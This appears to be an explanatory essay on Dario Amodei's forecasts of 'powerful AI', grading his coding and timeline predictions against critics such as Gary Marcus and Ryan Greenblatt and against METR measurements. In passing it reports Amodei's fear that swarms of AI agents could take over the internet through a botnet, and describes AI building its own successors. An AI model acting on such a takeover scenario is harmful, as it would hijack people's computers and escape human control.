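# Dario Amodei's short AI timelines: the critics and the track record

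## What Amodei has forecast, and in what words

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a cofounder of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. His forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive draw attention because he runs one of the few companies that might build it, and because his standing matters to investors. Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its share sale listed his reputation as a risk factor, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

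Amodei has said since October 2024 that AI able to outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields could arrive around 2026 or 2027. Some critics answer that he has a product to sell. Others doubt the technology will be ready by then, or think the economy will absorb it slowly even if it is. Each objection depends on what he forecast, and his wording has varied a good deal.

### What counts as powerful AI

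Amodei dislikes the usual term, AGI (artificial general intelligence), and prefers "powerful AI". He defined it in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024 about the good that such systems might do, as a model with six properties:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult codebases from scratch.
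2. It has every channel that a person working remotely has, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments or give people instructions, with more skill than the most capable humans in the world.
3. It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and carry it out alone, asking for clarification when it needs to, as a smart employee would.
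4. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The computing resources that trained it can run millions of copies of it. Each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world or other software may hold it back.
6. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups of them specially trained for particular jobs.

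His shorthand for the whole is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

The list is demanding because a system has to meet all of it at once. A model that proves an open theorem has supplied one example under the first property, but that doesn't show it can also run a research project for three weeks, better than the best humans and in a million copies. The number of copies depends on chips as much as on the model's ability. Amodei matched his figure of millions to the computing clusters he expected to exist by about 2027.

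### The date, from 2024 to late 2026

Amodei first gave the date almost in passing, in his 2024 essay. He wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and added in the same sentence that it could take much longer. He then set the question aside, assumed powerful AI would arrive reasonably soon, and discussed the five to ten years after that.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Amodei said he did not know whether AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would come by 2027, but he doubted that it would take much longer. In February, in a statement on the AI Action Summit in Paris, he expected a "country of geniuses" "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". The 2030 date matters more because the forecast can be shown wrong if that year passes without such AI, while calling an earlier date possible commits him to little.

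Anthropic then repeated the forecast in its advice to the White House, with varying degrees of confidence. In its 6 March response to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's request for comments on a national AI plan, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On the first page, the company wrote that powerful AI technology "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. In the blog post presenting the submission, Anthropic wrote "we expect", narrowed the window to late 2026 or early 2027, and attributed the expectation to *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei had written only "could".

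The firmest date also applies to a somewhat weaker version of the definition. In both March texts, Anthropic described abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel Prize winners, whereas Amodei had described something smarter than them. Anthropic also left the millions of copies and the superhuman speed off its list of properties.

In autumn 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, published *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He attributed the prediction, which appeared in a company blog post, to Amodei, to Anthropic and to Jack Clark, another cofounder. Clark had confirmed that September that something like it remained the company's view. Greenblatt knew of no other AI company with an official timeline. His attribution to Amodei seems right, because a chief executive is responsible for a forecast when his company tells a government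 "we expect" and cites him for it, unless he corrects it.

Amodei's own next essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), was softer. He wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" but could also be considerably further out. Later in the essay he gave it a decent chance of arriving within one to two years and a very strong chance within the next few. He based this on the scaling laws, the observation that AI systems get predictably better as developers add computing power and training tasks. He also pointed to a feedback loop in which AI, already writing much of Anthropic's code, was speeding up work on the next generation of models.

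Amodei presented "1–2 years" as a repetition of what he had written in *Machines of Loving Grace*, but two years from that essay is October 2026, and two years from the new one is January 2028. A reader therefore has to convert each restatement into a calendar year before grading it.

In June 2026, Amodei used stronger but conditional wording. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws continued "for only a year or two longer", which points to mid-2027 to mid-2028.

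By autumn Amodei was writing mostly about the speed of AI progress. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its own successors, and that companies now had to slow down. He repeated the call in an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He also gave a new date, fearing that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, similarly expected "quite scary" capabilities within six months to a year, according to Ma's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI was surpassing human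 capabilities "in domain after domain", but neither this nor his earlier autumn remarks changed the window he had given in June.

| Date | Who and where | Words | Deadline | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei, essay | "could come as early as 2026" | None | Possible |
| January 2025 | Amodei, Davos | Unsure of 2027, but not much longer | Loosely, the late 2020s | Expected, without a firm year |
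| February 2025 | Amodei, statement on the Paris summit | "possibly by 2026 or 2027"; "almost certainly no later than 2030" | End of 2030 | Possible by 2027, nearly certain by 2030 |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, submission | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | None | Possible |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, same submission | "will be built during this Administration" | January 2029 | Flat assertion |
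| March 2025 | Anthropic, blog post | "we expect"; "late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Expected |
| January 2026 | Amodei, essay | "could be as little as 1–2 years away" | None | Possible |
| June 2026 | Amodei, essay | "likely", if scaling laws hold "a year or two longer" | Mid-2028 | Expected, on a condition |

### How to grade "could" and "expect"

Neither "we expect" nor "could" specifies a probability, so any number attached to them is an interpretation. Greenblatt took "we expect" to mean more than 50% and "could" to mean perhaps more than 25%, and settled on about 50% as Anthropic's forecast for early 2027.

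Suppose one forecaster gives powerful AI a 25% chance of arriving by early 2027 and another gives it 50%. A common way to score them is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so a lower score is better. If powerful AI does not arrive by then, the 25% forecaster scores 0.25² = 0.0625 and the 50% forecaster scores 0.5² = 0.25, four times as much. If it does arrive, the 50% forecaster again scores 0.25, but the 25% forecaster scores 0.75² = 0.5625.

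A single miss is also weak evidence against a forecaster. If a sceptic had put the chance of arrival at 5%, and so the chance of non-arrival at 95%, the miss would favour the sceptic over the 25% forecaster by 0.95 to 0.75, or about 1.3 to 1, and over the 50% forecaster by 0.95 to 0.50, or 1.9 to 1. That is a reason to trust the sceptic somewhat more. An arrival would favour the two forecasters over the sceptic much more strongly, by 5 to 1 and 10 to 1 respectively. Greenblatt likewise argued that nobody should conclude too much from one failure, because even a well-calibrated forecaster's 50% predictions fail half the time. He added that those who made the prediction should still admit the failure and revise their views.

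"Could", with no probability attached, is consistent with a 25% chance or a 2% chance, so no outcome can refute it. "As early as" has a similar effect because it gives only the earliest date in a range. Someone who gives 2026 a one-in-four chance may well think 2029 is a better single guess. Amodei's 2024 sentence therefore cannot be proved wrong the way Anthropic's "we expect" can, and it deserves less credit if powerful AI arrives on time.

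### In the laboratory and in the economy

By Amodei's definition, powerful AI exists once a laboratory has a system with the six properties, even if nobody outside the laboratory has used it. Diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, follows at a different pace. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, noted that Amodei separates what the models can do from how fast society adopts them.

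In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei found it equally implausible that superior intelligence would remake the world within seconds or days and that it would add very little. He listed things that would slow down even a country of geniuses. Experiments on cells and animals take time because cells and animals grow at their own speed. Particle physicists have too little data to choose between their many theories, and intelligence alone cannot supply more. Some systems are chaotic, laws and habits change slowly, and physics sets limits. Amodei expected intelligence to find ways around many of these obstacles eventually, but he did not say in what order or how fast.

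This distinction is easily lost in retelling. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* reported the March 2025 forecast as an expectation that powerful AI would "reach consumers as early as next year", but Anthropic had written only that such systems would emerge. Weak productivity figures in 2027 would therefore not show that the forecast had failed, nor would booming sales of AI products show that it had succeeded.

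### Late or wrong

If powerful AI arrived in 2028, Anthropic's "late 2026 or early 2027" would have been too early, but Amodei's outer limit of 2030 would still hold. So would his central reason, that continued scaling leads to powerful AI within a few years. The forecast would then be late. It would be wrong if 2030 passed with nothing like powerful AI in sight, or if scaling stopped producing gains well short of the definition of powerful AI. Without a limit like Amodei's own 2030, any failed prediction could be excused as late.

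Anthropic's deliberate slowdown could delay what Amodei has forecast, though so far only slightly. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and has put off pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14 days almost laughably short. He assumed, for the sake of argument, six more generations of Claude once AI begins to improve itself in earnest. On that assumption the waits add up to 84 days, or about four months with the six-week delay. This could excuse a slip from early to mid-2027, but hardly one to 2029. If Congress passed the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants written into law, the waits would add up to between a year and a year and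 a half over the same six generations, enough to excuse a longer slip.

In early December 2026, the window of "late 2026 or early 2027" is still open, and Greenblatt set the start of July 2027 as the date for declaring the prediction false. Amodei has also given timeframes for narrower predictions, saying that AI would write 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025, could displace half of entry-level knowledge workers within five years, and could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

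## The coding forecast and the charge of commercial bias

Anthropic gains when investors, engineers and governments believe that powerful AI is near, so some critics think Amodei's predicted dates should be given less weight. His forecast about computer code is the best test of that view because it included a number and a deadline that has now passed.

Amodei made the forecast on 10 March 2025 at an event of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in "three to six months", and that in a year "we may be in a world" where it wrote practically all of it. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions. The first part was a firm forecast with a deadline of 10 September 2025. The second part is much harder to grade because he said only that it "may" happen.

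### Whose code, and which code

Amodei did not specify whose code he meant. If he meant all code everywhere, he missed by a wide margin. In September 2025, two reporters at The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade the forecast, and it gave an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence, but large companies' figures were no higher. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* cited more than 25% at Google in late 2024 and around 30% at Microsoft in April 2025. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, cited a January 2026 study in *Science*, which found that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions in American programmers' code on GitHub, a site where developers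 share code, and a smaller share in other countries. These figures were probably out of date when they appeared, since use of the tools was growing quickly, but none is close to 90%.

Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the startup Julius AI, told The Information that AI might well be drafting 90% of frontend code, the part of an application that users see. He thought the share was much lower for backend code, which runs behind it.

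A more charitable reading limits the forecast to Anthropic and to merged code, meaning code accepted into a shared codebase. In autumn 2025, Amodei told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether Claude was now writing 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that it was "on many teams", though not uniformly. Many journalists reported only the first answer.

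Greenblatt (2025), in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, did not think the prediction had come true. He estimated from public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees that AI wrote about 50% of the company's merged code, and that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. This was an outsider's estimate, and he urged Anthropic to publish a precise figure.

The company's figures stayed inconsistent for some months. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, put the share across the company at "pretty much 100%", but an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan it was between 70% and 90%. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* finally defined the measure, reporting that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. In October, LeMagIT's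 *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), a report on the filing for Anthropic's share sale, gave 90% in its headline. According to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), the amended filing put Claude's share of contributions to the codebase at over 90% in September 2026.

Anthropic therefore seems to have passed 90% between May and September 2026, 14 to 18 months after Amodei said it would take three to six months. Greenblatt had expected 9 to 15 months, which was much closer, though perhaps a little early.

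The forecast looks most accurate if every useful piece of code counts, including scripts that someone runs once and throws away. By that definition, Greenblatt thought AI's share of the code at Anthropic in October 2025 was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, so Amodei may have been roughly on time. But this share is hard to measure and depends heavily on what one includes, so a forecaster could defend many different numbers by choosing the definition afterwards. Greenblatt also doubted that most listeners had understood Amodei to be counting code this way.

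The blogger John Gruber had marked the first anniversary of Amodei's forecast in his calendar, expecting a laugh, but Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) was kinder than he had planned. He thought AI might well be generating 90% or more of all lines of code written that day, and that Amodei was wrong only in being "too facile". Gruber argued that people were using AI to make applications and libraries that nobody would otherwise have written, so it was not simply replacing code that people would have typed. He was guessing at the share, but his point about the extra code affects how to interpret any such figure.

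### Why 90% of the lines is not 90% of the work

An engineer whose AI writes 90% of their code is not necessarily ten times as productive, for two reasons.

Writing code is only part of an engineer's job. Suppose an engineer spends 30% of the week writing code and the rest planning, reviewing and talking to colleagues. If AI does 90% of the code writing without taking any of her time, it frees 27% of her week. She can then do about 1.4 times (1/0.73) as much work as before.

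AI also makes code easier to produce, so people produce more of it. Suppose the same engineer still writes her usual 1,000 lines by hand, while AI adds 9,000 lines of tests, charts and small tools. AI's share is again 90%, but AI has not replaced any of her work. The only gain is the value of the extra 9,000 lines, which may be small. For reasons like these, Greenblatt guessed that a 90% share would make Anthropic's engineers less than twice as productive.

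Anthropic's own measures of productivity differ widely. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic called "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without any AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. If that is right, Greenblatt's guess was too low for the models of 2026, but people are not very good at judging how long their work would have taken without a tool.

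金融界 reports a third-quarter figure of more than 45 times the 2024 average, but the news item is machine-written, so the figure needs confirming. If it is right, output in lines of code rose more than fivefold in one quarter, and few people would conclude that the engineers became five times as productive in that time.

People also have to read what the machines produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, employees' AI agents logged six hours for every hour the employees worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person.

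One reader of Greenblatt's post suggested instead measuring how much longer Anthropic would take to ship the next Claude if it could not use the current one for coding. That would be much harder to estimate than a share of lines of code, but it is closer to what people want to know.

### What the miss costs him

The log score, another common way to compare forecasters, measures how far off the forecast was. It compares the probabilities two forecasters gave the actual outcome and expresses their ratio in bits, where one bit is a factor of two.

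Greenblatt took "three to six months" to imply a middle guess of about four and a half months, and so roughly a 65% chance of success within six months and a 35% chance of failure. A hypothetical critic who gave success a 25% chance would have given failure 75%. The forecast failed when measured by merged code, so this critic outscores Amodei by log₂(0.75/0.35), or about 1.1 bits. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour the critic by about 2.1 to 1. If the forecast had succeeded, Amodei would have outscored the critic by log₂(0.65/0.25), or about 1.4 bits.

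A single miss like this is modest evidence, and the score does not depend on how late he was. A forecast that came true a week after its deadline would lose the same 1.1 bits as one that came true a year after.

### The Davos forecast of January 2026

Amodei made a larger claim at Davos in January 2026. Nolan reported his prediction that within six to twelve months AI might be doing most or even all of a software engineer's work from start to finish. That window opened in July 2026 and closes in January 2027, so it is too early to grade the prediction.

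Some evidence supports him. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks its staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the results, which is a reason for some caution. The junior share of the company's technical hires also fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the employment study.

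But the same account reports that Anthropic tripled in size within a year and that the number of technical jobs was still growing. In September the company said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). That is far below the 90% share of code contributions for the same month, though research is not the same as software engineering.

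The forecast already looks close to true at Anthropic if "most" of the work means writing and testing code. It will probably be wrong if the phrase means the whole job, from deciding what to build to approving the result, across the industry, because agents still depend on people to choose their tasks.

### How believing in short timelines pays

Investors will pay more for a company if they expect its AI to become far more capable. Engineers who could work almost anywhere have a reason to choose the company they think will build that AI. Officials have more reason to listen to a company if they expect its technology to matter during their own term, and Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 to expect that. The argument doesn't require anyone to lie. A founder who sincerely expects powerful AI in 2027 will find it easier to raise billions than one who expects it in 2045, so the people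 running such companies will tend to be those who expect it soon.

Several critics have made versions of the charge of commercial bias. Ross Kelly, who wrote the ITPro article, argued that the developers of AI coding tools have a vested interest in hyping them. Greenblatt wrote that Amodei had an incentive to imply that his prediction was true and that AI was progressing faster than it was. He was less worried by the aggressive forecast than by Amodei's failure to admit plainly that it had been wrong.

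Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The initial sale raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported. The banks then took up their option on additional shares, which raised the total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic (2026) sold another $26.0 billion privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, for a combined $119.5 billion.

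*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. That is about $67 billion a year, so investors paid roughly 22 times annual revenue for the company's shares. They were paying mostly for future growth. Mowshowitz also found that the core business plan is to "close the loop" by having AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. Investors who think AI is decades away from building better AI would have little reason to pay such a price.

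Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, would not buy the shares. In *Just say no to Anthropic's IPO*, written when the expected valuation was still up to $1.4 trillion, Marcus (2026) called that an astronomical sum for a company with nearly $900 billion in future liabilities. He added that Anthropic had never made a profit, except possibly in one heavily subsidised quarter. He thought the talk of trillions came mostly from projections that assumed revenue would keep growing as it had in the spring. Revenue growth slowed from 147% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

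Mowshowitz agreed that growth had slowed but considered the company profitable. He pointed to its positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and to the $131 billion it still held of the $141 billion it had raised. He said the reported loss of about $80 billion arose because a rise in the share price forced the company to revalue notes that were due to become shares. However, a company can have positive cash flow without making a profit, and Anthropic told investors in its amended filing to expect its losses to continue and its growth to slow.

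Marcus's argument is about Anthropic's share price, and it could hold even if powerful AI arrived in 2027, because the company might build it and still earn too little to meet its commitments. The argument matters for the charge of bias because a share price that depends on rapid growth gives Anthropic a reason to keep predicting rapid progress.

The filing is more cautious than Amodei's interviews. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages cover risks, including the risk that the models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safeguards in place. The filing also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported. These warnings are not strong evidence of candour, because the law requires companies to disclose risks and disclosure gives them more protection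 if investors sue.

Some critics think the warnings are part of the sales pitch. The rentierdigital.xyz post *Anthropic Said AI Might Build Itself. Then Filed for IPO* noted that Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* three days after filing confidentially for its IPO, and called this a strategy. The timing is suggestive but weak evidence, since Anthropic publishes so often that it will usually have something out near any given date. Mowshowitz also thought the filing played the danger down and tried to make Anthropic sound like a normal company, which would be odd if alarm helped sell shares.

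### Whether the motive explains the dates

Amodei's call in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down seems to count against the charge of commercial bias. A slowdown could cost Anthropic sales, so the call is some evidence that he believes his forecasts. But the company's own delays have been short so far, and Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that it will not hold back on its own. A rule that bound every company would cost Anthropic less than slowing down alone. The call also rests on the claim that AI is advancing very fast, which is what his commercial incentive would lead him to say, so it is hardly any evidence that the forecasts are right.

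Forecasters with no stake in Anthropic have also moved towards 2027, which is more telling because Amodei's motive cannot explain their dates. But they are not completely independent of him, because much of what outsiders know about how AI speeds up work inside the laboratories comes from the laboratories themselves.

A commercial motive makes a claim weaker evidence for someone who cannot check it, but does not make the claim false. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Amodei would say "soon" if powerful AI really were close, and a 10% chance that he would say it if it were not. Hearing him say it should then multiply a listener's odds that powerful AI is close by nine. If commercial pressure raised the second chance to 60%, the same statement should multiply the odds by only 1.5. These numbers are invented, but the general point is that a commercial motive reduces the weight of his word,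 not the weight of benchmark results or a published count of merged code.

An unbiased forecaster makes mistakes in both directions. If early and late misses were equally likely and independent, six early misses in a row would happen by chance one time in 64. Amodei's record is too short for such a test. The coding forecast was about a year early, and "absolutely true" was an overstatement in the same direction, but both concern the same quantity and should count as one error. The Davos forecast and the early-2027 window for powerful AI will soon add to the record.

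Even if Amodei's forecasts repeatedly proved too early, that would not show that money was the cause, because sincere enthusiasts make the same mistake. The commercial explanation would gain support if his misses were larger than those of equally optimistic people with nothing to sell, if he corrected overly cautious forecasts faster than overly bold ones, or if Anthropic's informal claims regularly exceeded its formal ones. There is already some sign of the last pattern. "Absolutely true" and "pretty much 100%" both came from informal remarks, and the figures that Anthropic later published with a definition were lower. That is a good reason to give its executives' offhand claims about their own progress less weight than a number that comes with a date and a method.

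A dated forecast that came true early would count in Amodei's favour. In September 2026 he told CBS News that he had not appreciated how fast AI would progress, which is the opposite error to predicting progress too soon. But he was not correcting any particular forecast, and a company about to sell shares can comfortably admit to underestimating AI progress.

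## Sceptics of powerful AI by early 2027

Amodei's commercial motive is a reason to trust his word less, but it doesn't settle whether the technology will be ready on his schedule. Gary Marcus and Ryan Greenblatt both doubted it would be, for different reasons. Marcus thinks language models have a basic flaw that more computing power will not fix. Greenblatt thought the models were improving fast, but not fast enough to meet the early 2027 date.

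### Marcus's case against scaling

Language models learn from examples, and Marcus has argued since 1998 that systems of this kind do badly on cases unlike their examples, a problem known as distribution shift. A model trained on thousands of tenancy disputes may handle an ordinary one well but go wrong when the facts combine in a way not found in its examples. If Marcus is right, more data makes more cases familiar but doesn't teach the model to handle unfamiliar ones.

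In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus wrote that AI still had weaknesses he had pointed out as early as 2001, in factuality, reasoning and compositionality (building new meanings out of known parts). He also argued that the scaling laws, unlike laws of physics, are generalisations that hold only for a limited time. A month later, in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) wrote that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI after roughly half a trillion dollars of investment.

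Marcus has remained sceptical. At the end of August 2026, Elon Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) doubted this because models still make things up and the best human writers can still do things that machines cannot.

Marcus thinks powerful AI is possible. He wrote in January 2025 that AI would presumably overcome all these weaknesses someday, and in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) he called superintelligence "presumably true eventually". He has also admitted that he was "flat out wrong about investors" when he doubted that OpenAI would raise another big round. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he allowed that one could argue reliability is improving, though perhaps too slowly to justify the money spent.

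Marcus scored himself right on 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025, including his prediction that AGI would not arrive that year. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of many people's forecasts, supports him on AGI by grading Musk's opposite prediction "mostly false". But several of the 17 were safe. For example, he predicted that hallucinations (confident false statements) and "reasoning flubs" would continue, and a single bad answer could satisfy either prediction. He gave no probabilities, so nobody can compute a Brier score for him.

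His riskier predictions did worse. He thought, with medium confidence, that the valuations of major AI companies could start to fall in 2025, and then that 2025 would be remembered as the peak of the bubble. Anthropic's record share sale in November 2026 is strong evidence against the second prediction, though a later crash could still make 2025 look close to the peak. He also predicted no AGI in 2026 or 2027. With a few weeks of 2026 left, he looks right about that year.

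Marcus has bet money on a more precise claim. In December 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, producing a Pulitzer-calibre book and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, which is a year away, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, the bet is worth taking for Brundage only if he is at least 91% sure of winning (20/22).

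### Greenblatt's case from the trends

Greenblatt did not need a flaw in the technology. In November 2025 he gave powerful AI by early 2027 a probability of about 6%, while thinking it more likely than not within ten years. To make the forecast gradable, his post for Redwood Research turned Amodei's definition into three tests of what the AI could do:

1. Automate AI research, fully or virtually so, and advance AI without human help at least as fast as human researchers would.
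2. Automate the scientific research that people can do remotely, at any given company or laboratory in most relevant fields.
3. Automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

The tests are about what AI can do, so passing them doesn't require enough chips to replace everyone at once. The prediction fails if, at his July 2027 cut-off, AI is obviously incapable of all three.

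Greenblatt's main evidence was the growth in AI time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, had found that time horizons on software tasks were growing exponentially. Greenblatt extended the trend to December 2026 and got about 16 hours at a 50% success rate and 3 hours at 80%. He thought real engineering inside an AI company was harder than METR's tests, so he halved the figures, which left about eight hours, or one working day, at the 50% rate.

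Amodei's date required much faster progress than the trend Greenblatt was extending, in which AI's time horizon doubled about every six months. Greenblatt took the schedule of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, and compressed it so that powerful AI arrived in March 2027. On that schedule, AI would handle day-long tasks by March 2026 and two-week tasks by June. To get there from his estimate of 1.5 hours in October 2025, the time horizon had to double about every two months until March and then about every month until June.

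He also expected delays after AI had mastered engineering. Matching a decent engineer is easier than matching the best, and the last few missing skills might be the hardest to train. Even if engineers worked ten times faster, AI progress might speed up by only about 70%, because research also needs good ideas and computing power for experiments. He was most sympathetic to the counterargument that AI had gone from being almost unable to work alone on software to being fairly good at it in about 18 months, so another 18 might be enough.

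### How 2026 compared with the milestones

Most of the public evidence on these milestones comes from Anthropic, and much of it is employees' estimates of their own speed. In November, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) cited the latest estimate, a speedup of about twelvefold based on informal staff reports.

| Date | What Greenblatt thought Amodei's date required | What happened | Result |
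|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers 1.8 times as fast; AI completes most day-long tasks | METR's February estimate, halved as Greenblatt suggested, gives about 6 hours; staff reported about four times the output | Roughly met |
| June 2026 | Engineers almost 3 times as fast; AI completes most two-week tasks | Engineers merged eight times as much code as in 2024; Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May | Speed plausible; task length unproven |
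| September 2026 | Engineers about 5 times as fast; AI completes most tasks of many months and 90% of those lasting a few weeks | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development; staff reported about twelvefold by early November | Speed probably met; the rest unproven |
| December 2026 | AI automates all or virtually all research engineering | People still choose much of the work and check it | Not met by early December |

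In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The margin of error ran from about 5 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. Even so, AI was close to the end-of-year level on Greenblatt's trend.

The figures for merged code are harder to interpret. Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to estimate from the eightfold rise how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become, and others at METR disagreed with the result. One reader pointed out that if half of an engineer's time goes on work other than coding that AI cannot speed up or replace, and no code is wasted, output can at most double. So AI had sped up much of that other work too, or much of the new code was worth little, and probably both to some extent.

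Greenblatt had expected December 2026 to look like the March row, with engineers about 1.75 times as fast, and progress was clearly faster than that. But full automation of engineering, the milestone closest to powerful AI, has not arrived on schedule. He had said in advance that if engineers were three times as fast by June and AI usually completed multi-week tasks, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%.

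### What changed forecasters' minds

In April 2026, Greenblatt raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering). New models had beaten his expectations several times in a row, and Claude had written a C compiler, a program that turns code into machine instructions, almost entirely alone.

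He identified a clear error in his earlier forecast. He had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's tests. It turned out to be about twenty times longer, and perhaps far more. On such tasks, an AI can write its own tests, run them and keep fixing whatever fails.

This partly answers Marcus's objection about reliability. Suppose a project has 100 steps and the AI gets each one right 99% of the time. It will finish without an error only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If testing catches and repairs nine in ten errors, the error rate falls to 0.1% a step and the project succeeds about 90% of the time. An AI that makes mistakes at individual steps can therefore still complete long projects if most of those mistakes are easy to detect and repair.

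Much work lacks such a check. When Greenblatt set AI to work on two very large software projects, it completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a hard AI research problem, it made only between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mostly because it was bad at finding ideas and choosing between them. He thought this kind of judgment was improving much more slowly than the ability to carry out tasks. His forecasts had moved a lot, but his median date for AI contributing more to AI research than all the humans in the field was still early 2031.

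The larger shift came in November, after METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who conducted about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models.

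METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

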